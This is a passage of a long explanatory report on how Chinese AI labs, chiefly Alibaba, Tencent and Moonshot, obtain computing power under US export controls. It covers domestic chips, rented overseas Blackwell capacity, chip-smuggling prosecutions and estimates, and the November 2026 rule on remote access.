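### T-Head's chips

Wu's answer to the shortage was T-Head, which makes the Zhenwu line of AI chips. Alibaba could have started designing these around large language models sooner. Lin told the January panel that colleagues from the chip team had asked him in 2021 what models would look like in three years, about the time it takes to develop a chip. They wanted to know whether to bet on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, and on models that handle images as well as text. Lin didn't dare to commit and replied that he might not even be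 at Alibaba by then. Both bets would have been right, and he said he regretted not pushing harder.

T-Head had shipped 470,000 chips by March 2026, according to VectorShift's *2026 Q3 summary*, a digest of Alibaba's results call that may be machine-written. Most of them were probably weaker than the Zhenwu M890, which Alibaba Cloud began selling in August in supernodes like Huawei's. Li reports that an M890 supernode can run models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and that Alibaba was already using these supernodes to serve Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The next chip, the V900, is due in early 2027, with three times the M890's computing performance.

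These chips were clearly good enough for serving. On the November call, Wu said Alibaba was using its own chips to train the next generation of Qwen, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). This was more significant because Chinese labs had mostly used domestic chips only for serving their large language models.

Wu's statement is better evidence than the press reports about DeepSeek V4 because he made it on the record to investors in a company listed in New York, where a false claim carries legal risk. But he expected the chips to fully support training at the largest scale by the first quarter of 2027, which implies that they didn't yet. "Training" could mean the whole pretraining run, or only reinforcement learning or training smaller versions of the model. Alibaba also had a reason to present its chips favorably, because T-Head had just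 filed confidentially for a stock-market listing.

Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, was more sceptical and thought that Chinese chips could handle some serving but that training frontier models still required the most advanced processors, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The next Qwen will be a fairly direct test of this if Alibaba says which chips it used for which parts of the work.

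Even if the chips are good enough, they may be scarce for a while. Wu expected T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027, and cloud growth to return to more than 50 percent in the second half of 2028. Until then, Alibaba must rely on the Nvidia chips it already has, other Chinese makers' chips and whatever T-Head can get manufactured. The Maybank analyst Benjamin Ho told Kok and colleagues that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was already running at 98 percent of capacity. The best T-Head chips will go first to Alibaba's own model development and a few close partners. Wu's order of priority from 2025 therefore still held, and ordinary cloud customers would still have to wait.

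### Tencent's stockpile

Tencent, which makes the Hunyuan models, had sounded much more relaxed about chips. In May 2025, a month after the H20 ban, its president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips in stock to train several more generations of models. Later that year, Tencent's managers said that it had enough for its own needs, and that the shortage mainly limited how many GPUs it could rent to cloud customers. Tencent therefore put its researchers ahead of its cloud business, which it could do because it makes most of its money from games, advertising and payments.

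Lau was less confident on 18 November 2026, two days after BIS announced the new rule. He called the curbs "unfortunate" and said Tencent's next model would take longer to train, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). "It sets everyone back in China," he told analysts. The rule didn't take away any chips Tencent already had in China. If it delayed the next Hunyuan model, Tencent must have been planning to train at least partly on chips abroad, and the stockpile that was supposed to last several generations was no longer enough after eighteen months.

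## Moonshot's Kimi: a start-up that rents its computing power

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has no data centres or chip designer of its own, and no parent company with a stockpile of chips. When a rental contract ends, it has to find another at the going price, and a change in the law can rule out the next contract. Alibaba and DeepSeek can keep running the chips they bought years ago, even if the US bans more exports.

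Renting did, however, let Moonshot use better chips than Alibaba was allowed to buy. US rules barred the sale of Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, but until November 2026 those companies could lawfully rent them in data centres abroad.

### Kimi K2: more learning from each token

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has 1.04 trillion parameters and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens. Its design follows DeepSeek's V3 closely, including latent attention, but it has 54 percent more parameters and uses 13 percent fewer of them for each token. The method used above for V4-Pro gives a rough figure for its pretraining:

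3.7 × 10²⁴ × (32.6 ÷ 37) × (15.5 ÷ 14.8) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations

That is slightly less than V3 needed. Moonshot's engineers chose the design after small experiments that varied the number of experts the router could choose from but always used 8 per token. To reach the same prediction error, a model with 64 experts needed 1.69 times as much computation as one with 384, and a model with 256, the number in V3, needed 1.15 times as much.

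Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads, the parallel units that compute how relevant each earlier token is. Using 128 heads instead of 64 would have reduced the prediction error by only about 1 percent, but increased the computation for serving a 128,000-token conversation by 83 percent.

The best-known part of K2's training is its optimiser, the rule that turns the errors in each training step into changes to the weights. AdamW, the usual optimiser, sets the size of each weight's change from that weight's own recent history. Moonshot used Muon, which updates a whole table of weights together and evens out the change so that a few dominant patterns don't account for most of it. In earlier tests, Moonshot's researchers had found that Muon produced substantially better models than AdamW with the same data and compute.

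Muon had a weakness at large scale, which was that some of the relevance scores kept growing. In a test on a model with 53 billion parameters, the highest score passed 1,000, a level that can make the prediction error jump or ruin the run. K2's engineers added a check after every step. If the highest score S in a head exceeds a limit τ, the program multiplies both of the weight tables that produce the score by

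√(τ ÷ S)

The score is a product of the two tables' outputs, so shrinking both tables brings it back to the limit, τ. If the limit is 100 and the score is 400, halving each table lowers the score to 100. Moonshot calls the combination MuonClip. K2 trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without any jumps in its prediction error, while DeepSeek had several when it trained V4.

The engineers also got more training value from high-quality text by having a language model reword it in different styles. They tested this on an early copy of K2. After training on the same encyclopedia text ten times, it correctly answered 23.8 percent of a set of short factual questions. After training once on each of ten rewordings, it correctly answered 28.9 percent, with roughly the same amount of computation.

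None of these methods depends on the type of chip. They would save an American lab as much as they saved Moonshot.

### Training on H800s

Moonshot trained K2 on H800s, a chip that Nvidia had stopped selling to China almost two years earlier. Its engineers rejected two of the methods DeepSeek had used on the same chip. The first, DualPipe, keeps an extra copy of the weights in memory, which would have taken up too much space for a model with more than a trillion parameters. The second was calculating with 8-bit numbers, which seemed to make the model worse in early tests, so the engineers used 8-bit numbers only to store some intermediate results. They moved other results to the servers' ordinary memory and fetched them back just before the chips needed them, while the chips kept calculating.

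K2's training program could also run on any multiple of 32 servers, with eight chips in each. The engineers explained that training often takes place under "dynamic resource availability". They didn't mention rental contracts, but a lab that rents its servers would want a program that can run on however many it can get.

In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in November 2025, Moonshot's team said it used H800s, which weren't as good as the best chips in the United States. The team said it also had fewer chips, but made good use of every one.

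### The $4.6 million figure

The session took place a few days after Moonshot released K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons step by step and uses tools as it goes. CNBC had reported, based on one unnamed source, that the model cost $4.6 million to train, but had not been able to verify the figure. Willison (2025) quotes the passage in *Kimi K2 Thinking*.

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder and chief executive, told the Reddit users that this was "not an official number". He said the cost was hard to quantify because "a major part is research and experiments", according to *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025). Zhang (2025), writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost, reports that Yang also mentioned failed experiments. Yang didn't offer a different figure or say that this one was too low.

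The number makes sense as the price of one training run. DeepSeek needed 2,664,000 GPU-hours to pretrain V3, and K2 took about 92 percent as much computation. At V3's speed and DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour:

2,664,000 × 0.92 × $2 ≈ $4.9 million

K2's training probably ran a little slower than this, because its chips didn't calculate in 8 bits. So $4.6 million could be a fair estimate of the rental cost of K2's final pretraining run, and CNBC's source may have made a similar calculation. That amount wouldn't also cover the experiments Yang mentioned or the reinforcement learning that turned K2 into K2 Thinking.

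Moonshot's next model, K2.5, came out in early 2026. It could handle images, and it could split a task into parts and work on them all at once, in what *Kimi K2.5* (2026) calls an "agent swarm". In another Reddit session, the team said it would keep putting more compute into reinforcement learning, according to a reposted press article, *Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms*.

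### What Moonshot disclosed about K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far. Its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, puts K3's "scaling efficiency" at about 2.5 times K2's. This seems to mean that K3's recipe needs about 40 percent as much compute as K2's to reach the same quality. Moonshot also acknowledges in the announcement that K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

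Part of the saving comes from a new kind of attention. In most of K3's layers, each attention head replaces the growing record of the conversation with a fixed table of 128 by 128 numbers, or 16,384 in total, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary head of the same width would store 256 numbers per token, so it would fill the same space after 64 tokens.

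The program updates the table each time the model reads a token. SemiAnalysis gives the basic rule, from an earlier method that Moonshot's engineers built on:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − βₜ (Sₜ₋₁kₜ − vₜ) kₜᵀ

S is the table, k is the new token's key (a list of numbers that works like an address), v is the information to store at that address, and β sets the size of the correction. Multiplying S by k gives what the table currently holds at the address. The bracket is the difference between that and v, which the rule subtracts. If k has length 1 and β is 1, looking up the same address afterwards gives exactly v. Moonshot's version also fades older contents, at a separate rate for each part of the table.

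A table of fixed size has to forget things, which is presumably why K3 keeps a form of latent attention in its remaining layers.

Moonshot's engineers had to write new kernels with CUTLASS, an Nvidia library, to make this attention fast enough for training. Late in the project, an early version of K3 did most of the kernel work. Moonshot also tested finished models by giving each up to 24 hours to speed up kernels for Nvidia's H200 and for a chip from an unnamed competitor. K3 did about as well as Claude Fable 5. Models that can do this could help labs that have to rewrite their kernels for Chinese chips.

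Reinforcement learning for K3 used 51 million sandboxes, which are small isolated computers where the model can try software tasks. Sandboxes can run on ordinary processors, which the AI chip rules don't restrict. But the model still needs AI chips to write each attempt, and codepointer thinks the compute for this stage came from savings on attention and kernels.

### The chips behind K3

The launch announcement for K3 doesn't name the chips used to train it. In July, The Information cited three anonymous people as saying that Moonshot had used Nvidia chips, including Blackwell chips. The report confirmed part of a public statement by Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official.

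The article describes these chips as off limits to Chinese companies. However, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models. The simplest reading is that much of K3's training took place on Blackwell chips in other countries and was legal at the time.

In November, Bloomberg described documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Blackwell B300 chips inside China, where nobody could lawfully have supplied them (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if they are genuine, the deal covered only a small part of the computing power that a model like K3 needs, since 32 servers is the smallest cluster that K2's training program could use.

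### The subscription pause

On 19 July, within days of the launch, Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions, saying that demand over the previous 48 hours had come close to the limits of its GPU capacity. Existing subscribers kept their access, and the company promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added chips (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models.

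K3's size made the problem worse. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 H100s. Moonshot recommends running it on groups of at least 64 chips with fast links between them. The company reduces the load by storing text it has already processed, and says more than 90 percent of the input in coding work comes from this store.

Moonshot had to serve every K3 user itself that week, because it hadn't yet published the weights that would let other companies run the model.

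K3's price was high for a Chinese model but did little to reduce demand. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, about 18 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro after its price cut. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which compares the K3 and R1 launches, reports that K3 ran at 32.9 tokens per second and, unlike R1, wasn't sold as a cheap substitute for American models.

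It is hard to say how much export controls contributed to the pause. Almost any company would struggle with a sudden surge in demand for a model this large. But an American start-up in the same position could have ordered or rented the newest chips anywhere, including in the United States.

MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up that also publishes its weights, kept its models small, unlike Moonshot. Its M2 model, from October 2025, uses 10 billion parameters per token, less than a third of K2's number, so it is much cheaper to serve. MiniMax reported that the reinforcement learning for its previous model, M1, took 512 H800s three weeks and would have cost about $535,000 to rent. This comes to roughly 258,000 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of V3's total. MiniMax had also tried a form of attention that needs less computation in M1, but it returned to the ordinary kind for M2 because the shortcut weakened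 the model on long chains of reasoning. Moonshot took a bigger risk by using a similar shortcut in K3, which is more than ten times M2's size.

### November 2026: the rented chips become harder to get

Moonshot was planning K4 before or soon after it released K3's weights. By late July it was looking for more Blackwell chips to train K4, which would be significantly larger than K3, as Chen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*.

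Money wasn't Moonshot's main obstacle. In September, the company was considering a Hong Kong stock-market listing that would raise about $5 billion, with Western banks involved. Constantin, in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (2026), points out that the controls restricted chips but not capital.

Then BIS announced its rule on overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November. That week Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to two anonymous people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) identifies the chips as Blackwell Ultra, the type that includes the B300.

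The number of chips isn't public, but the price gives an idea. Renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October, according to an index quoted by The Business Times. At that rate:

$150 million ÷ $7.72 ≈ 19.4 million chip-hours ≈ 2,200 B300s for a year

That is about as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, and each is much faster. Together they have a TPP of about 124 million, ten times the level at which the new rule requires a licence. A three-year contract would have covered a third as many chips, which is still more than three times the limit. The number was probably higher, since long contracts usually cost less per hour. Moonshot seems to have lost capacity it was counting on for later, since the reports describe a deal to get access rather than chips already in use.

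Moonshot was also reportedly trying to rent Nvidia chips from European neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described the search on 6 November, ten days before BIS announced the rule. Later that month, Reuters' sources said Moonshot had stepped up this effort, but the new rule applies in Europe as well. Without a licence, a European data centre can provide its Chinese customers with the equivalent of about 214 B300s in total, far too few to train a model larger than K3.

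Moonshot also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to the same sources. It would join a long queue behind DeepSeek and the big internet companies, and Radar Digital reports that TSMC and Samsung had suspended chip supplies to China because of new US rules. It helps Moonshot that Alibaba, one of its investors, already serves K3 on its own Zhenwu chips. But training K4 on Chinese chips would be much harder than serving K3 on them, and Moonshot's training kernels are written for Nvidia chips.

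Zhipu is less exposed to a US rule on renting chips abroad because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. But it too had apparently been counting on overseas chips for GLM-5.5.

### When K4 might arrive

Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in early 2026 and K3 in July 2026. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the interval could grow to twelve months or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, which would delay K4 from early 2027 to around the middle of that year.

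The forecast describes the worst case and comes from unnamed people. Moonshot didn't immediately respond to Reuters. The rule allows small rentals without a licence and larger ones with one, so Moonshot may keep some of its access, which would shorten the delay. K4 is also supposed to be much larger than K3 and might have taken longer than six months on any chips. A person familiar with Moonshot said that American companies' safeguards against distillation had slowed its work too, so a late K4 wouldn't by itself show how much the loss of rented chips had slowed Moonshot down.

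## Smuggled Nvidia chips

Some of Nvidia's best chips reach China without the licence that US law requires. One advantage of smuggled chips over chips rented abroad is that an open-weight lab won't lose them if US law changes, because they are already in China.

Large-scale smuggling seems to have started only after BIS banned the H800. Gregory Allen, a CSIS researcher, told a House committee that there was no public evidence of it before October 2023, but that industry sources said it was under way by early 2024.

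### What prosecutors allege

The largest criminal case involves Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, Steven Chang of its Taiwan office, and a contractor, Willy Sun. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at their direction in 2024 and 2025 and sent many of them on to China.

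Prosecutors allege that most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, but they give a specific amount for only one period. They say at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025, just after the H20 ban. News reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026) and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. It said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

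In a smaller case in Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* values the H100s and H200s that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. CyberScoop describes the full $160 million as sales to Chinese businesses, but the plea deal suggests that much less arrived. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, cites the plea deal for its figure of 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. At about $25,000 a chip, the price in some of Epoch's other cases, $160 million would buy 6,400 chips.

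Uko (2026) reports in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* that the head of a Californian technology company was arrested in autumn 2026 over $300 million worth of servers. In Taiwan, prosecutors had indicted nine people in August and alleged that 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 590 chips. If the prosecutors are right, servers of the kind in the disputed Moonshot rental documents were reaching China.

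Prosecutors' public accounts of these cases name no open-weight lab as a buyer.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, may have been a bigger source of smuggled chips than any of these defendants except those in the Super Micro case. According to reporting quoted by Epoch, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia had found servers accounting for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.

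The suspicion that Megaspeed sent chips to China rests largely on those 50,000 missing chips, but they could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia didn't check. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit trade, examined Megaspeed's ownership and found only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the department requested records from Nvidia in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore that June, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. House Democrats have asked whether officials ever halted the inquiry, and gave the Commerce Department until 1 December 2026 to produce records.

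On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that his country would continue its own investigation (AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026)). Megaspeed says it cooperated with the American inspections and takes export law seriously. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Megaspeed was not among the five American prosecutions that EconoTimes listed on 1 December, so no court has yet tested the allegation that its missing chips are in China.

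Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said repeatedly in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CyberScoop. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed shows that the company took at least one suspicion of diversion seriously, though it doesn't prove him wrong.

The government has since made it harder to ship chips through Southeast Asia. Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. BIS cited an "unacceptable risk of diversion".

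### How many chips in all

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the total from known cases. The table gives the median of each estimate, with the 90 percent range in brackets. H100-equivalents express a mix of chips as the number of H100s with the same total computing power.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
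| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The first estimate, a median of about 140,000 chips, comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist modelled two ways for chips to reach China, through many small sellers and through a few cloud companies acting as fronts, and gave the small sellers much more weight.

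For the small sellers, Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. They put the first between 38 and 150, because journalists and their own search had each found about 70 vendors advertising banned chips online. They put the second between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The geometric middle of each range gives

75 vendors × 1,565 chips a year ≈ 117,000 chips

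which is close to their median. The result depends heavily on sales per vendor, the less certain of the two numbers. If every vendor sold only 200 chips a year, which Grunewald and Fist give as the rough average in news reports, the total would be 15,000. They chose a higher range because reporters had found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and a few large dealers can outweigh dozens of small ones.

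They also found 132 online listings for banned chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call this data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings may be fake.

ChinaTalk's estimate uses the 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist and projects it into 2025, so it isn't independent evidence about 2024.

Epoch estimated smuggling in two ways, one from the Chinese side and one from the export side. The first used much the same vendor model as Grunewald and Fist and gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. The second added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Epoch's combined estimate of about 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025.

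Epoch assumes that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of the smuggling, but allows for a range of 10 to 80 percent. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be good guides to chip smuggling. Dividing 282,000 by a quarter would give more than 1.1 million, so Epoch seems to have discounted the allegations by about half before scaling them up.

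Two entries, Super Micro with 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed with 111,000, make up almost 90 percent of Epoch's list of allegations. Prosecutors have said that about a fifth of the Super Micro amount reached China within a specific period, and the Megaspeed figure comes from an incomplete count. If Megaspeed's chips turn up in its census, the export-side estimate would have to fall a lot.

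China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion difference. But customs figures from two countries often differ for other reasons, such as goods passing through a third place, and not all servers contain AI chips.

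Smugglers have very likely moved more than 100,000 chips, because the criminal cases, the market in China and the trade data all point to a large business. The evidence is much weaker on whether the total is 300,000 or a million. None of these estimates shows how many chips went to DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu and how many to other companies, universities or the state. Using Chinese government records, C4ADS found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

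### The allegations about DeepSeek

Claims that DeepSeek had banned chips began within days of R1's release. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang told CNBC, without offering evidence, that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but couldn't discuss them because of the export controls. Wang was then head of Scale AI, an American company that supplied training data to DeepSeek's rivals.

SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepSeek had access to 50,000 chips covers the H100's whole generation, including the H800 and the H20. DeepSeek could have bought most of those chips lawfully, so the estimate doesn't confirm that it used smuggled ones.

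In June 2025, Reuters quoted an unnamed senior State Department official as saying that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s and had tried to get around the controls through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Nvidia knows what it sold and to whom, but might not know what DeepSeek bought from a reseller.

In December 2025, The Information reported, citing six anonymous people, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it considered the account far-fetched and had seen nothing to substantiate it, but that it followed up any tips.

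Two months later, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips. The official said the government believed the chips were in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, but wouldn't say how it had learned this. The location matters because DeepSeek could still lawfully have rented such chips abroad. China's embassy in Washington objected to the politicisation of trade and technology but didn't deny the claim. DeepSeek didn't respond.

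All of these claims come from anonymous sources, and the public has seen no invoices, serial numbers or photographs. The official may have had good intelligence, but the government also had a political interest in showing that DeepSeek depended on American chips. The two reports may also share a source, which would make the second weaker corroboration.

The best evidence from DeepSeek's side is still Liang's leaked remark to investors about noncompliant chips. It doesn't specify their type or quantity, but it is consistent with what the American officials say. DeepSeek probably got some banned chips. It is less certain that the company trained V4 on them, although the technical report suggests the use of some kind of Nvidia hardware.

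A few thousand Blackwells would have been enough. Epoch's figures imply that a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. If it also ran 2.5 times as fast as DeepSeek's H800s did in training V3, it would do about 960 trillion operations per second. For V4-Pro's estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,000 such chips would need:

1.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3,000 × 9.6 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.8 million seconds ≈ 44 days

So a number of smuggled chips too small to change the national estimates much could be enough for the final pretraining run of a leading open-weight model, but not for all the experiments behind the model or for serving it to millions of people.

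### What smuggled chips cost a lab

The most obvious drawback of smuggled chips is their price, but accounts of it vary. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 weren't substantially more expensive than chips bought legally in the United States, and that they arrived within weeks. Epoch puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price, and lists one dealer who sold about 2,000 chips worth some $50 million for $103 million and another who sold 4,800 chips worth $180 million for $230 million. At $25,000 a chip, doubling the price would add about $50 million to the cost of a cluster the size of V3's. High-Flyer could probably have afforded that, but it would be a serious expense for a young start-up.

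Orders are also small. One vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, so a lab would need about eight such orders to match the 2,048 chips used to train DeepSeek-V3. The servers might come from different makers and have different network cards, which makes them harder to combine into one training cluster. Mismatched servers are much easier to use for experiments, generating attempts in reinforcement learning, and serving users, because each server can work largely on its own.

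Nvidia says it provides service and support only for authorised products, so a lab with smuggled chips has to arrange its own repairs and buy spares in advance at black-market prices. Lawful customers can usually get broken chips replaced under warranty. If each chip failed once in 50,000 hours on average, a training run that used as many chip-hours as V3's would have about 56 failures.

The legal risk falls mostly on people outside China. Selling the chips isn't illegal within China, according to Epoch, and the defendants in the American cases are mainly brokers and executives of supplier companies. A Chinese lab instead risks its other business abroad. BIS could put it on the Entity List, as it did with Zhipu for other reasons, and a company that wants Western banks to handle its share sale, as Moonshot does, would have to answer difficult questions about its hardware. DeepSeek described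 its H800 cluster in detail when it published V3. A lab that trained on smuggled chips couldn't do the same without giving American investigators evidence against its suppliers.

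## Renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres

A Chinese lab didn't need a smuggler to get the use of Blackwell chips while it could still lawfully rent them abroad.

### Why renting needed no licence

US export rules cover things that change hands or cross borders, such as a shipped chip or a file of code that someone abroad can download. A cloud customer receives only the results of a chip's calculations. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside these rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated software similarly, letting foreigners use programs on American servers as long as they couldn't download them.

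BIS wrote the first opinion thirteen years before it restricted AI chips, and it kept to that position until November 2026.

In a rental arrangement, a data-centre operator from outside China buys the chips, installs them and pays for the electricity. The Chinese lab signs a contract for a number of chips, copies its training data and code to the operator's storage, starts the run from China, and downloads the weights when the run ends.

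Distance is hardly an obstacle to training models overseas. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which take up about 59 terabytes at four bytes each. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would send them abroad in about 13 hours and return V3's 671 billion parameters, at one byte each, in nine minutes. The heaviest traffic in training is between the chips, inside the data centre.

Renting also seems to have avoided the Chinese government's controls on which Nvidia chips could enter the country, because the rented chips stayed in places such as Malaysia.

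### The AI Diffusion Rule and the guidance of May 2026

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was partly an attempt to restrict China's use of offshore data centres, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies needed no licences, China faced a presumption of denial, and the countries in between could expect approval up to a limit.

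*Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a paper on US AI policy, gives that limit as a combined TPP of 790 million for each middle-tier country from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its allowance by adopting export controls like those of the US, and cloud companies vetted by the US government could build data centres there without their chips counting against it. A country with 50,000 H100s for all its own companies and universities would have had few left to rent to Chinese labs.

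Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That same month BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and nothing replaced the country limits for the next eighteen months.

Dropping the rule also left some doubt about whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies still covered their subsidiaries abroad. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). (D:5 is the US government's list of countries under an American arms embargo, which includes China.)

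The guidance covered who received the chips rather than who used them. For the next five and a half months, Chinese firms abroad needed a licence to buy the chips but not to rent them. For example, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy Blackwell servers for its own data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy the same servers and rent them to the subsidiary without one.

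### How much Chinese firms rented

Overseas data centres supply roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research that Kok and colleagues report. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips used through the cloud, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Thirty percent of 2.8 million would be 840,000, close to the one million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress projected for the end of 2026.

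Rentable chips were not in short supply worldwide. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were available to rent. It starts from the roughly 20 million that American chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that don't run clouds, and the compute set aside for the leading American labs. Renting one million H100-equivalents would take up about a ninth of the remaining supply.

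The Institute for Progress expected the overseas total to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which matches ChinaTalk's figure only by coincidence. The increase of 1.8 million equals about 500,000 B300s. The projection predates the November rule, and most of those chips would have had to be delivered in 2027, which the rule now makes difficult.

The known deals vary a lot in size. Moonshot's abandoned contract in Indonesia was worth $150 million. In Malaysia, bankers were working on a $480 million loan to pay for Nvidia chips at a data centre that would serve ByteDance. The size of the loan suggests that banks saw a Chinese tenant as a good source of income.

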